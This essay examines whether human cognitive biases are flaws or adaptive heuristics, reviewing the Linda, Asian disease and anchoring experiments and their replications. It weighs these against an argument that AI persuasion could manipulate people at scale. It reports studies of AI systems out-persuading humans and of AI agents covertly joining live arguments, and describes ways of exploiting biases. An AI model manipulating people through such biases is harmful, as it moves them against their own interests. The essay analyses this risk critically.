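# Human cognitive biases as exploitable flaws or adaptive heuristics, and the risk of AI persuasion

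## How human bias is supposed to give AI power over people

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated norm of good reasoning. Psychologists have described many since the 1970s, and lawyers and economists have worried for decades that anyone who understands a bias can profit from it. The same worry now extends to artificial intelligence. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can converse fluently with millions of people at once, and developers can train them towards almost any measurable result, including changing people's minds. The argument is that if human judgment has predictable weak points, a machine trained to persuade will find them.

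Psychologists disagree about whether human reasoning has exploitable flaws. Some regard the shortcuts people reason with as a persistent source of error, while others consider them sensible because nobody has the time or information to work everything out. The dispute is much older than chatbots, but warnings about manipulative AI often take the first view for granted.

### The basic terms

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. A traveller in an unfamiliar town uses one when she picks the fuller of two restaurants and ignores the menus, prices and reviews. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes heuristics as fast, automatic rules that trade accuracy for efficiency. This is the common description, although some psychologists deny that faster judgments have to be less accurate.

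Calling a judgment mistaken requires a norm of reasoning, a standard to compare it with. For a restaurant bill, the norm is arithmetic. For gambles, economists usually use expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two bets that each either lose €10 or win €20. The first has equal chances of losing and winning, while the second has a two-thirds chance of losing. If only the money counts, the first bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5 on average, and the second is worth ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = €0. Someone who wants money and takes the second bet has therefore broken the norm. The encyclopedia also distinguishes norms from advice. The axioms of arithmetic are the standard for a child's sums, but nobody would give a child the axioms to improve them.

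A bias is a systematic error. A shopper who adds up her basket in her head and gets totals that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low makes mistakes but has no bias. By contrast, *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) points out that buyers see $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. This error runs in one direction, so a shop can predict it and set prices accordingly.

Exploitability is the degree to which another party can use a person's way of reasoning to gain at that person's expense. In *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, an essay on the design of chatbots, Liu (2025) imagines a student who asks for study resources and sees three: a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced "platinum package" that adds little. The package is a decoy that makes the paid course look like the safe, balanced choice, so the seller of the course gains even if the free textbook would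 have done. However, some biases give nobody a way to gain, and useful rules can also be exploited. A restaurant owner can exploit the traveller by filling the window tables with friends, even though the traveller's rule of choosing busy restaurants serves her well on most nights.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Both a doctor who talks a patient into a vaccination and a swindler use it. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, as when an estate agent invents a rival bidder, though its exact definition is disputed.

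### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting AI to manipulate people through their biases rarely appears in one piece. Put together from its various statements, it has five premises, and it is convenient to call the whole the exploitability argument:

1. Human judgment departs systematically from sound reasoning.
2. The departures are stable: they survive learning and changes of context.
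3. Someone who knows them can move people far against their own interests.
4. AI optimised to persuade will find and use them better than humans do.
5. People and institutions will not adapt in time.

The conclusion is that AI will be able to manipulate people on a large scale.

The argument needs each premise for a different reason. Systematic errors (premise 1) are of little use to an exploiter if people stop making them once they have been harmed, so the errors must also be stable (premise 2). The effects must also be large (premise 3). A price of $9.99 may tip a purchase, but that does not show that exploiting bias can empty someone's savings or reverse their politics. Advertisers, preachers and confidence tricksters have searched for weak points for a very long time, so a machine has to do better than they did to create a new danger (premise 4). Premise 5 is about timing, since a trick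 that everybody learns to recognise within a year does limited damage.

An objection to one of the premises weakens this argument but doesn't show that persuasive AI is safe. An AI system might still persuade people by presenting a large amount of plausible evidence, without exploiting any bias.

### Who argues this way

Much of the argument predates chatbots. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, an article on American product liability law, Hanson and Kysar (1999) started from psychologists' finding that people err in predictable ways. They added that educated people make these errors too and that people do not readily unlearn them. They then reasoned, as economists would, that if people systematically behave in nonrational ways, "others will exploit those tendencies for gain". Their main example was the hazard warning. Other legal scholars had proposed that regulators word warnings to suit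 known biases, so that consumers would see risks accurately. Hanson and Kysar replied that a manufacturer can use the same knowledge to make a risk look smaller than it is, through advertising and pricing as well as the label. They expected market incentives to push firms to do this "whether consciously or not", because the market rewards whatever sells.

The best-known prediction about AI comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In an October 2023 social media post, he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and foresaw "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News). In the post, Altman asserts roughly half of premise 4, that AI will out-persuade humans, and gives no mechanism.

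Altman came closer to the rest of the argument two years later, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Altman said someone had once warned him never to think he was immune to propaganda: "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." This is an informal version of the claim that everyone has a weak point that enough searching will find. Altman himself feared an accident in which one model talks with the whole world, learns from it, and subtly convinces people of something that nobody intended. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade.

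The prediction has fared well in text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Public alarm has also grown. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expected many people, perhaps including himself, to be "one-shotted", or overcome at once, by super-persuasive machines. Tadepalli doubts that success in experiments carries over to elections and social media.

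Liu warns that AI systems can exploit human biases "for scalable behavioral manipulation". In a long exchange, a single confident answer can become the anchor for what the user considers afterwards. A vivid anecdote can outweigh the base rate (how common something is overall), and repeated agreement can harden a mistaken belief. Because a chatbot adjusts its wording turn by turn, small pushes can add up. Yet Liu also calls heuristics adaptive shortcuts and denies that they are failures of reasoning. This suggests that one can fear exploitation without believing the mind is defective, so psychologists' dispute over whether biases are flaws does not neatly separate those who are worried about AI persuasion from those who are not.

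Some research on AI manipulation includes the link to bias in its definitions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of AI agents that covertly joined live arguments, defines manipulation as the "structured activation of predictable inferential shortcuts". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also makes exploiting vulnerabilities in how people judge central to its definition. Anyone who starts from such a definition has already accepted much of premises 1 and 2.

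The purest version of the idea that biases are fixed flaws appears in an online forum post. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world* compares the brain to "a kludge of spaghetti code" running outside the environment it evolved for, and infers that it must contain exploits, as badly written software does. The post proposes finding them with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which tries many options and shifts towards whichever ones get results. Such algorithms are widely used. The post also claims that influence systems become ten times as effective every four years, but it gives no measurements to support this.

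Ginis and Klein, in an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, make the software comparison more carefully. They describe an optimisation process that learns from billions of interactions which psychological triggers work, without any human attacker. They also name two limits of the comparison. Misuse of software is fairly easy to identify because software has an intended function, which human thought lacks. Software also has owners who will pay to defend it, but nobody owns human attention in that way. The lack of a paying defender is, in effect, a reason to believe premise 5.

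Others defend premise 5 on different grounds. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that much more powerful models, embedded in people's lives for months or years, could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology. Amodei answers the objection that people might acquire some immunity to propaganda by arguing that such defences will require comparably powerful AI. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, Steinhardt (2026) observes that many of today's harms fall on people who were already vulnerable, such as children and the elderly, and expects them to spread to "in the worst case, everyone". Steinhardt also recommends independent evaluations and clearer liability law, so the forecast is that institutions will be late unless they start now. Amodei and Steinhardt are both extrapolating from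 early cases to systems that do not yet exist.

### Two pictures of the mind

The heuristics-and-biases programme, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began, studies heuristics through the errors they produce. Researchers set problems that logic or probability theory can settle, then look for wrong answers that many people share. The usual explanation for such an error is that people used a quick intuitive rule instead of calculating. Kahneman later popularised the contrast between a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, effortful "System 2", with people falling back on System 1 when they are tired, distracted or upset. Hanson and Kysar call these errors "cognitive illusions", and the comparison with vision makes it seem plausible that they persist, since two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. This research is the evidence for premises 1 and 2, that judgment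 errs systematically and continues to do so. It supports premise 3 only indirectly, because a reliable error in a laboratory puzzle does not show that someone else could exploit it to cause a large loss.

The rival picture goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s called for a standard of rationality suited to creatures with limited information and computing ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. Classical theory requires the person to compute the digit, but guessing is more sensible if the computation would cost more than the prize. Two later schools build on Simon's idea. Ecological rationality is the view that a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which it is used, and resource rationality is the view that a mind reasons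 well if it makes the best use of limited time and computation. If either is right, some of the supposed errors behind premise 1 come from judging people by the wrong standard. Premise 2 also looks weaker, since people who fit their rules to their surroundings should change them when the surroundings change. This flexibility also bears on premise 5, although neither view implies that people adjust quickly. Neither view gives a general reason to reject premise 3, because a rule that fits one environment may fail in an environment that somebody else has arranged.

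Premise 4 is mostly a claim about machines, and neither picture can settle it. That takes experiments.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used what has become a common design, with nearly 77,000 British adults. Each participant rated agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a language model that had instructions to argue for a particular position, and afterwards rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

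effect = mean final rating in the treatment group − mean final rating in the control group

If the treated participants finish at 58 on average and the control participants at 49, the effect is 9 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, and the researchers adjust for each person's first rating to make the estimate more precise. Comparing people only with their own earlier answers would be less reliable, because ratings also change when people reflect longer or click carelessly. In the 2026 contest between AI systems and human experts, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject, so that the effect of simply having a chat would not be counted as persuasion. Compared with this group, the elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

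Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with the model GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from it did, a difference that can also be described as "41% more persuasive". An average also doesn't show how much each person moved. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Some studies therefore also count the people who switched sides. Among people who initially opposed a position in the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

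The scale has a more serious limit for the exploitability argument. A participant who changes her mind because she learned a true and relevant fact gets the same score as one who was tricked. Her rating of a government policy also does not show whether the change went against her interests, as premise 3 states. Measures of behaviour come somewhat closer to testing this, because participants have to give something up. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, though a donation to a children's charity is hardly the kind of loss premise 3 requires. Researchers can also check later how much of an effect lasts. One month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained.

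## Three standard biases and the dispute over what they show

Much of the evidence that human judgment errs systematically comes from short written problems. Psychologists have argued for decades over a problem about a woman called Linda, a choice between two responses to an epidemic, and an estimate made after watching a wheel spin. The original researchers found a large error each time. Critics then proposed readings of the tasks that made the popular answers sensible, and further experiments tested whether people read them that way.

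### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 Canadian students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and she had studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear protests. The students had to tick the more probable of two statements. The shorter one said only that Linda works as a bank teller, while the longer one added that she is an active feminist. 85% of them ticked the longer one.

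That answer breaks the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together cannot be more probable than either of them alone. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the probability that Linda is a bank teller splits into two parts:

P(bank teller) = P(bank teller and feminist) + P(bank teller and not feminist)

Neither part can be negative, so P(bank teller and feminist) cannot exceed P(bank teller). If 10 of every 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and 8 of those 10 were feminists, P(bank teller) would be 10% and P(bank teller and feminist) would be 8%. The rule holds for any numbers, whether or not being a feminist is related to being a bank teller.

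Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it matches a mental picture. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller. In a version with a longer list of statements, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance had a correlation of .98. When the researchers left out the character sketch and mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Doctors made the same kind of error in their own field. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, most ranked shortness of breath together with partial paralysis as more probable than partial paralysis. Across five medical problems, the doctors broke the rule in an average of 91% of direct comparisons.

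The main objection is that the students may have answered a different question from the one the experimenters had in mind. "Probable" can also mean plausible or believable. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that the situation pushes people towards these other meanings. They relied on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which listeners assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. Linda's life story would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, since the rule applies to anybody, so listeners settle on a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

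To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich solve the problem and then explain "probability" to an imaginary person with poor German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical explanation. This is suggestive, but the students explained the word after answering, so some may have been describing what they had just done. A further experiment is harder to dismiss. Some students first judged how typical Linda was of each category, so the life story had already served a purpose when they reached the question about probability. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students thinking aloud.

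Other words in the problem are ambiguous too. In "I invited friends and colleagues to the party", "and" covers everyone in either group, not just the colleagues who are also friends. And "bank teller", next to "bank teller and feminist", may suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) cites research in which 20% to 50% of participants seemed to draw that inference.

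Tversky and Kahneman anticipated several of these objections in 1983. They asked 119 people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which removes most of the reason to read "bank teller" as excluding feminists, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When they replaced the short statement with one saying that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, 57% still made the error. They also asked which statement people would rather bet $10 on, and 56% chose the feminist bank teller, although a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever the other bet wins and sometimes when the other bet loses.

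Their best reply is an experiment that avoids the disputed words "probable" and "and". Participants imagined a die with four green faces and two red ones, rolled 20 times, and picked a sequence that would win them $25 if it appeared. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front, green-red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never appear unless the shorter one does too. Yet 65% of those who played for real money chose the longer sequence, apparently because its extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die. Few of the people the researchers interviewed had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When the researchers put the argument to another group, 76% accepted it, which suggests that people can recognise the error once it is explained.

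The error also shrinks a lot when people think about numbers of individuals. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of students. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error, and this dropped to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before judging the combination. Across the Linda studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer compared, the median error rate was 87% when people ranked probabilities and 17% when they estimated frequencies. About half of that gap came from the change from ranking to estimating, rather than from the frequency wording.

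The two sides disagree about why frequencies help. Tversky and Kahneman argue that picturing 100 men makes it easy to see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that "how many" has a clear mathematical meaning, unlike "how probable". In their frequency version of the Linda problem, none of 20 students broke the conjunction rule.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, had already argued that people who judge both categories together can notice that one contains the other and correct themselves. They had therefore asked one group how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and another how many were bank tellers who were also active feminists. The median answers were "13–20" and "more than 50", respectively. Hertwig again suspected the word "and", and in 2001 he and Kahneman agreed to test this in joint experiments, with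 the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, compared "bank tellers and feminists" with the clumsier "bank tellers and are feminists", which should rule out the party-invitation reading. Hertwig predicted that the clearer phrase would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

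For Linda, Kahneman's prediction held in two of the three experiments and Hertwig's in one. In the first experiment, where people also judged an unrelated "filler" category, the error appeared with both phrases. Hertwig then proposed dropping the filler, and the error disappeared with the clearer phrase. Kahneman proposed adding five fillers and a ranking task, and the error returned. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, later ran a much larger test with 1,032 people and no fillers, the conditions that had favoured Hertwig. The table gives people's average estimates of how many women out of 100 like Linda fit each description.

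| Description | Mellers and colleagues, one filler | Mellers and colleagues, no filler | Mellers and colleagues, five fillers | Chandrashekar and colleagues, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In the large replication, the estimate for feminist bank tellers was about twice the estimate for bank tellers, and the clearer phrase made no difference. This is strong evidence against the ambiguity of "and" as the explanation. But the same participants read about James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists, and did not judge "Republicans and artists" to be more common than "Republicans". The James problem had also produced mixed results in 2001. The tendency to judge the combined category as more common therefore depends a good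 deal on the details of the story.

People still make some errors even when the odds are stated. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, describe a game in which a single player has ten poker chips, two of them blue, and must draw a blue one. A rival team has two players, one with the same mix and one with eight blue chips out of ten, and both must draw blue. The single player's chance is 0.2 and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In an earlier experiment with this kind of game, 29% of adults backed the team, but only 9% did when the single player's chance was high. Marshall and Meins found that people who made this error also tended to make the Linda type of error, which suggests that the two share a cause. Thinking aloud reduced errors about people but not errors about chips, so careful thought doesn't remove every error.

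Incentives and discussion also reduce the error. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, reran the Linda problem with a small payment for a correct answer and found significantly fewer violations than Tversky and Kahneman had reported. Letting people discuss the problem in groups reduced violations further. The famous 85% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people cannot grasp the rule, because it reflects an unclear question and no particular reason to think hard as well as a real tendency to judge by resemblance.

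### The Asian disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the standard example of framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A framing effect is a change in people's choices when the wording changes but the outcomes stay the same. Students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between these programmes:

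- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

Programme A won, with 72% of 152 students. Another group of 155 students read the same story but had different descriptions to choose from:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

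This time 78% chose the gamble, programme D. But if 200 of 600 people survive, then 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, as are B and D. All four programmes also save 200 people on average, since ⅓ × 600 = 200.

A person can rationally prefer either the certain option or the gamble, but the preference should not depend on how the options are described. This norm is called invariance. Tversky and Kahneman explained violations of it by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and to take risks when they hope to escape a loss, and the words "saved" and "die" set different reference points. Kahneman's *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* later connected framing with accessibility, the ease with which thoughts come to mind. Someone who reads about 400 deaths thinks of deaths and doesn't spontaneously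 work out how many people survive.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie disputed the norm in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Two logically equivalent descriptions can tell a listener different things, because speakers don't choose their words at random. In their experiments, people who saw a full cup lose half its water were more likely to call it "half empty" than people who saw an empty cup filled halfway. When participants had poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked for the half-empty cup, they tended to hand over the one that had been full. The choice of frame "leaks" information about how things stood before, or about what the speaker thinks of them. A friend who describes a surgeon's record in terms of patients who survived probably considers it a good record, and it is reasonable for a listener to infer this.

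This works well for descriptions of a single thing, such as meat that is "75% lean" or "25% fat", but less well for the disease problem. The story already gives the starting point, 600 expected deaths, so the frame reveals less about what happens if nobody acts. The frame could still reveal a recommendation, since an official who describes a programme by the 200 people it saves seems to favour it.

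Another linguistic objection is that "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will, in which case the two versions aren't equivalent. David Mandel's *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) found that many people read the numbers this way and that the framing effect disappeared when the text said "exactly". But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had also added "exactly", and they reported on their blog Data Colada in 2013 that the effect survived. The objection therefore explains the effect in some samples at best.

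A cleaner way to test whether people are responding sensibly to a speaker is to use wording that carries no useful information. Benedetto De Martino and colleagues did roughly this in *Frames, Biases, and Rational Decision-Making in the Human Brain* (2006). On each trial, participants received an imaginary £50 and chose between a gamble, shown as a pie chart, and a certain amount, described either as keeping £20 or as losing £30. All the sums were visible and the two descriptions alternated unpredictably over many trials, so participants could learn nothing useful about the options from the wording. They gambled on 43% of trials with the "keep" wording and 62% with the "lose" wording.

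Defenders of the information account can answer that people bring the habits of ordinary conversation into the laboratory. Someone who has learned from experience that frames carry hints may still respond to them when a computer picks the words. This answer is plausible, and it makes the habit sensible in general. But it also implies that people follow the habit where it has no value, which is enough to establish premise 1 of the exploitability argument.

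### Anchoring

The third experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the article that made the heuristics-and-biases programme famous. Participants watched the researchers spin a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

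The norm is that information with no bearing on a question should not affect the answer. A number that a lawyer or shopkeeper mentions may be informative, so moving towards it could be sensible. Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel because the number it landed on had no bearing on their question about the United Nations.

They supposed that people start from the number they have in mind, the anchor, and adjust it until the answer seems acceptable, usually stopping too early. A second experiment in the article shows this without any outside number. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Others saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards, and those with the smaller partial result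 gave lower estimates.

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues accept that people stop adjusting early but deny that this is a mistake. In *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018), they modelled estimation as a series of small mental adjustments. Each adjustment takes about the same time but removes less error than the one before. A sensible person stops when the next adjustment would no longer be worth the time, even though the anchor still has some influence on the answer.

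A simplified example shows how this produces the bias. Suppose that, with unlimited thought, someone would estimate 25% from what they know. Each adjustment halves the remaining distance to 25%. Each point of distance carries a penalty of 1 unit, and each adjustment takes 6 units of effort. A person who starts from 65 is 40 points away. The first adjustment cuts the penalty by 20 units and the second by 10. A third would cut it by only 5, less than the effort required, so the person stops at 35%. A person who starts from 10 is 15 points away. The first adjustment cuts the penalty by 7.5 units, but a second would cut it by only 3.75, so the person stops at 17.5%. The two people have the same knowledge and follow the same good policy, but their estimates differ because they started from different numbers.

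The model predicts that people adjust further when the penalty for errors is higher and less far when the penalty for taking time is higher. In *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the two penalties separately in an estimation task and found both effects, whether people generated the anchors themselves or the experimenters supplied them. This is good evidence that anchoring isn't a reflex, though it fits poorly with the original finding that payment made no difference.

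The account explains where people stop adjusting better than it explains where they start. They don't have to start from a number on a wheel, and starting from their own rough guess would usually require less adjustment. They may start from the wheel's number because the question forces them to consider it, but this means that whoever asks the question can choose the starting point. Even if people use the best available rule for when to stop, someone else can still predict the direction in which their answer shifts.

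### What the 1996 exchange was about

By the mid-1990s Gigerenzer had argued in a series of publications that "biases are not biases". Kahneman and Tversky answered in *Psychological Review* in 1996, the year Tversky died, and Gigerenzer replied in the same issue. In a bad-tempered exchange, Kahneman and Tversky called his version of their views a caricature, and Gigerenzer accused them of a "curious distortion" of his. They also disagreed more fundamentally about norms, evidence and what counts as an explanation.

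The argument over norms began with the meaning of probability. Frequentist statisticians apply the term only to repeated events, such as the share of smokers who develop a disease. To them, the probability that Linda is a bank teller has no meaning, so no answer about it can be wrong. Kahneman and Tversky called this "normative agnosticism" and found it far too permissive. Weather forecasters and sports fans often talk about the chances of single events, and a person who gives a 99% chance to both an event and its opposite has surely made a mistake. They added that anyone is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would consider it an error to deny this.

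Gigerenzer answered that context can change even this example. If a patient is about to die, a sensible listener will take the question to be whether death will come this week or later in the year, because otherwise there would be little point in asking. More generally, he objected to "content-blind" norms, which researchers choose in advance from logic or statistics and then apply to any story. He thought good reasoning starts with working out what the story and the question mean. This is a fair complaint about the Linda problem but a weaker one about the dice bet, where people had $25 at stake and therefore more reason to make sure they understood the question.

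Kahneman and Tversky disputed the idea that thinking in frequencies makes errors disappear. Besides the separate-groups version of the Linda problem, they cited an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients one after another and learned each time whether they had been right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, the participants estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease, and answered as if the two diseases were equally common. They ignored the base rate even though they had seen the frequencies for themselves. Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed that all frequency judgments were accurate. He complained that Kahneman and Tversky had not mentioned his group's models, which predicted when such judgments would be accurate.

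Gigerenzer also disagreed with Kahneman and Tversky about experiments that give different questions to different groups. He denied that such experiments could demonstrate a conjunction fallacy, because no participant gives two inconsistent answers. Kahneman and Tversky compared them with a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient takes both. If a group asked about feminist bank tellers gives a higher number than a group asked about all bank tellers, then people do not draw their answers from one consistent set of beliefs, even if no individual can be shown to have contradicted themselves.

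Gigerenzer's most lasting criticism was that labels such as "representativeness" are too vague to explain people's judgments. He compared them to Rorschach inkblots, into which researchers can read whatever they like. For example, researchers can attribute neglect of base rates to representativeness and overreliance on them to anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers don't need to define representativeness in advance, because they can measure it by asking people how well Linda fits each category, just as they can study loudness by asking people how loud a sound seems. This is a reasonable defence of their experiments, but it doesn't supply a theory of which shortcut people will use in a new situation, which someone would need to predict manipulation.

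The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. In 1996, neither defended the view that the mind has fixed faults that appear whatever the circumstances. Both accepted that people make far fewer conjunction errors when they compare frequencies directly, and Gigerenzer acknowledged that Tversky and Kahneman had shown this first. Kahneman and Tversky insisted that they had never considered heuristics insensitive to how a problem is presented.

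### Whether intelligence protects people

Keith Stanovich and Richard West approached the dispute by looking at who makes the errors. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), they reasoned that if the popular answer to a problem reflects a better understanding of it, more able people should give that answer at least as often as everyone else. They found the reverse on several problems. Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, were more likely to obey the conjunction rule and to choose consistently when they saw both versions of the Asian disease problem. This favours the textbook norms, at least for those tasks. But on certain base-rate problems the higher scorers were no more likely to give the textbook answer, which may mean that the norm or the wording was at fault.

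A sceptic could say that high scorers are just good at tests and recognise what a psychologist is looking for. Tversky and Kahneman's data fit either explanation. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error in a plain version of the Linda problem. But when the key statements were part of a longer list, doctoral students in decision science did no better than beginners.

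Stanovich and West later found the same pattern on a larger scale. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), they gave each student only one version of a problem, so that nobody could notice an inconsistency. With this design, framing, anchoring and conjunction effects were about as large among students with high SAT scores as among those with low ones. Students with higher scores were less prone to some other errors, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

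So intelligence seems to help people mainly when something alerts them to a conflict between their intuition and a rule they already know, which seldom happens in everyday life. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point in 1983, when they suggested that tests with separate groups may give a more realistic view of everyday reasoning. A patient, for example, rarely hears a treatment described in terms of both survival and mortality. An advertiser, a campaigner or a chatbot with something to sell would have no reason to offer both descriptions.

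### Which effects hold up

Psychologists have withdrawn or come to doubt many well-known findings since about 2011, when researchers began to repeat old experiments systematically and often could not reproduce the results. The classic judgment biases have replicated more reliably than most. The Many Labs project, reported by Richard Klein and colleagues in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated tests of 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The Asian disease effect replicated at about half its original size, and anchoring was stronger than in the original study.

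The Many Labs anchoring questions used factual statements instead of a wheel. For example, they told participants that the distance from San Francisco to New York was either longer than 1,500 miles or shorter than 6,000 miles, and then asked for an estimate. Both statements are true, and a reasonable person might take them as clues. The replication therefore confirms that numbers in a question pull answers towards them, but doesn't show that obviously random numbers have as strong an effect. Numbers that merely appear nearby may not influence answers at all. In the follow-up project, Many Labs 2 (2018), people estimated the sales of a smartphone called either the P17 or the P97, and the name had no detectable effect.

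Other famous results have fared much worse, especially in social priming, the study of how incidental words and images supposedly steer behaviour without people noticing. In the best-known experiment, participants walked more slowly down a corridor after sorting words associated with old age. Gigerenzer (2024) recounts in *The rationality wars* that Doyen and colleagues failed to replicate this in 2012, and that Kahneman, who had praised priming research in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, conceded that he had endorsed it uncritically. In Many Labs, a glimpse of the American flag did not make people more conservative, and a picture of money did not make them more favourable to the free market. Some of the older research on judgment is also in doubt. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1973 that people misjudge how often letters appear in different positions in words, because some words come to mind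 more easily. Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to replicate this in 1998 and found no such systematic bias.

The fear that AI could steer people with cues they never notice owes much to research on social priming, and the evidence for social priming has collapsed. The effects that have held up mostly come from information people can plainly see, such as a number they have to consider or the wording of their options.

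### How far this supports premises 1 and 2

Premise 1, that human judgment departs systematically from sound reasoning, still holds, but the effects are smaller than first reported. People choose bets that cannot be better than the alternative, and they gamble more when a screen shows the word "lose" than when it shows "keep". Those choices are wrong on any reading of the question. However, a large part of the original Linda effect came from ambiguous language and the way participants had to answer, and the framing effect shrank by half in careful replication. The researchers also picked problems on which they expected errors, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that their problems "do not provide an unbiased estimate" of how common these errors are.

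The rational reinterpretations weaken premise 1 less than they may appear to. If framing effects come from a good habit of listening for hints, and anchoring from a good policy on when to stop thinking, the mind is not defective. But its answers are still predictably off when the hint carries no information or someone has planted the starting point, and that predictability is all an exploiter needs.

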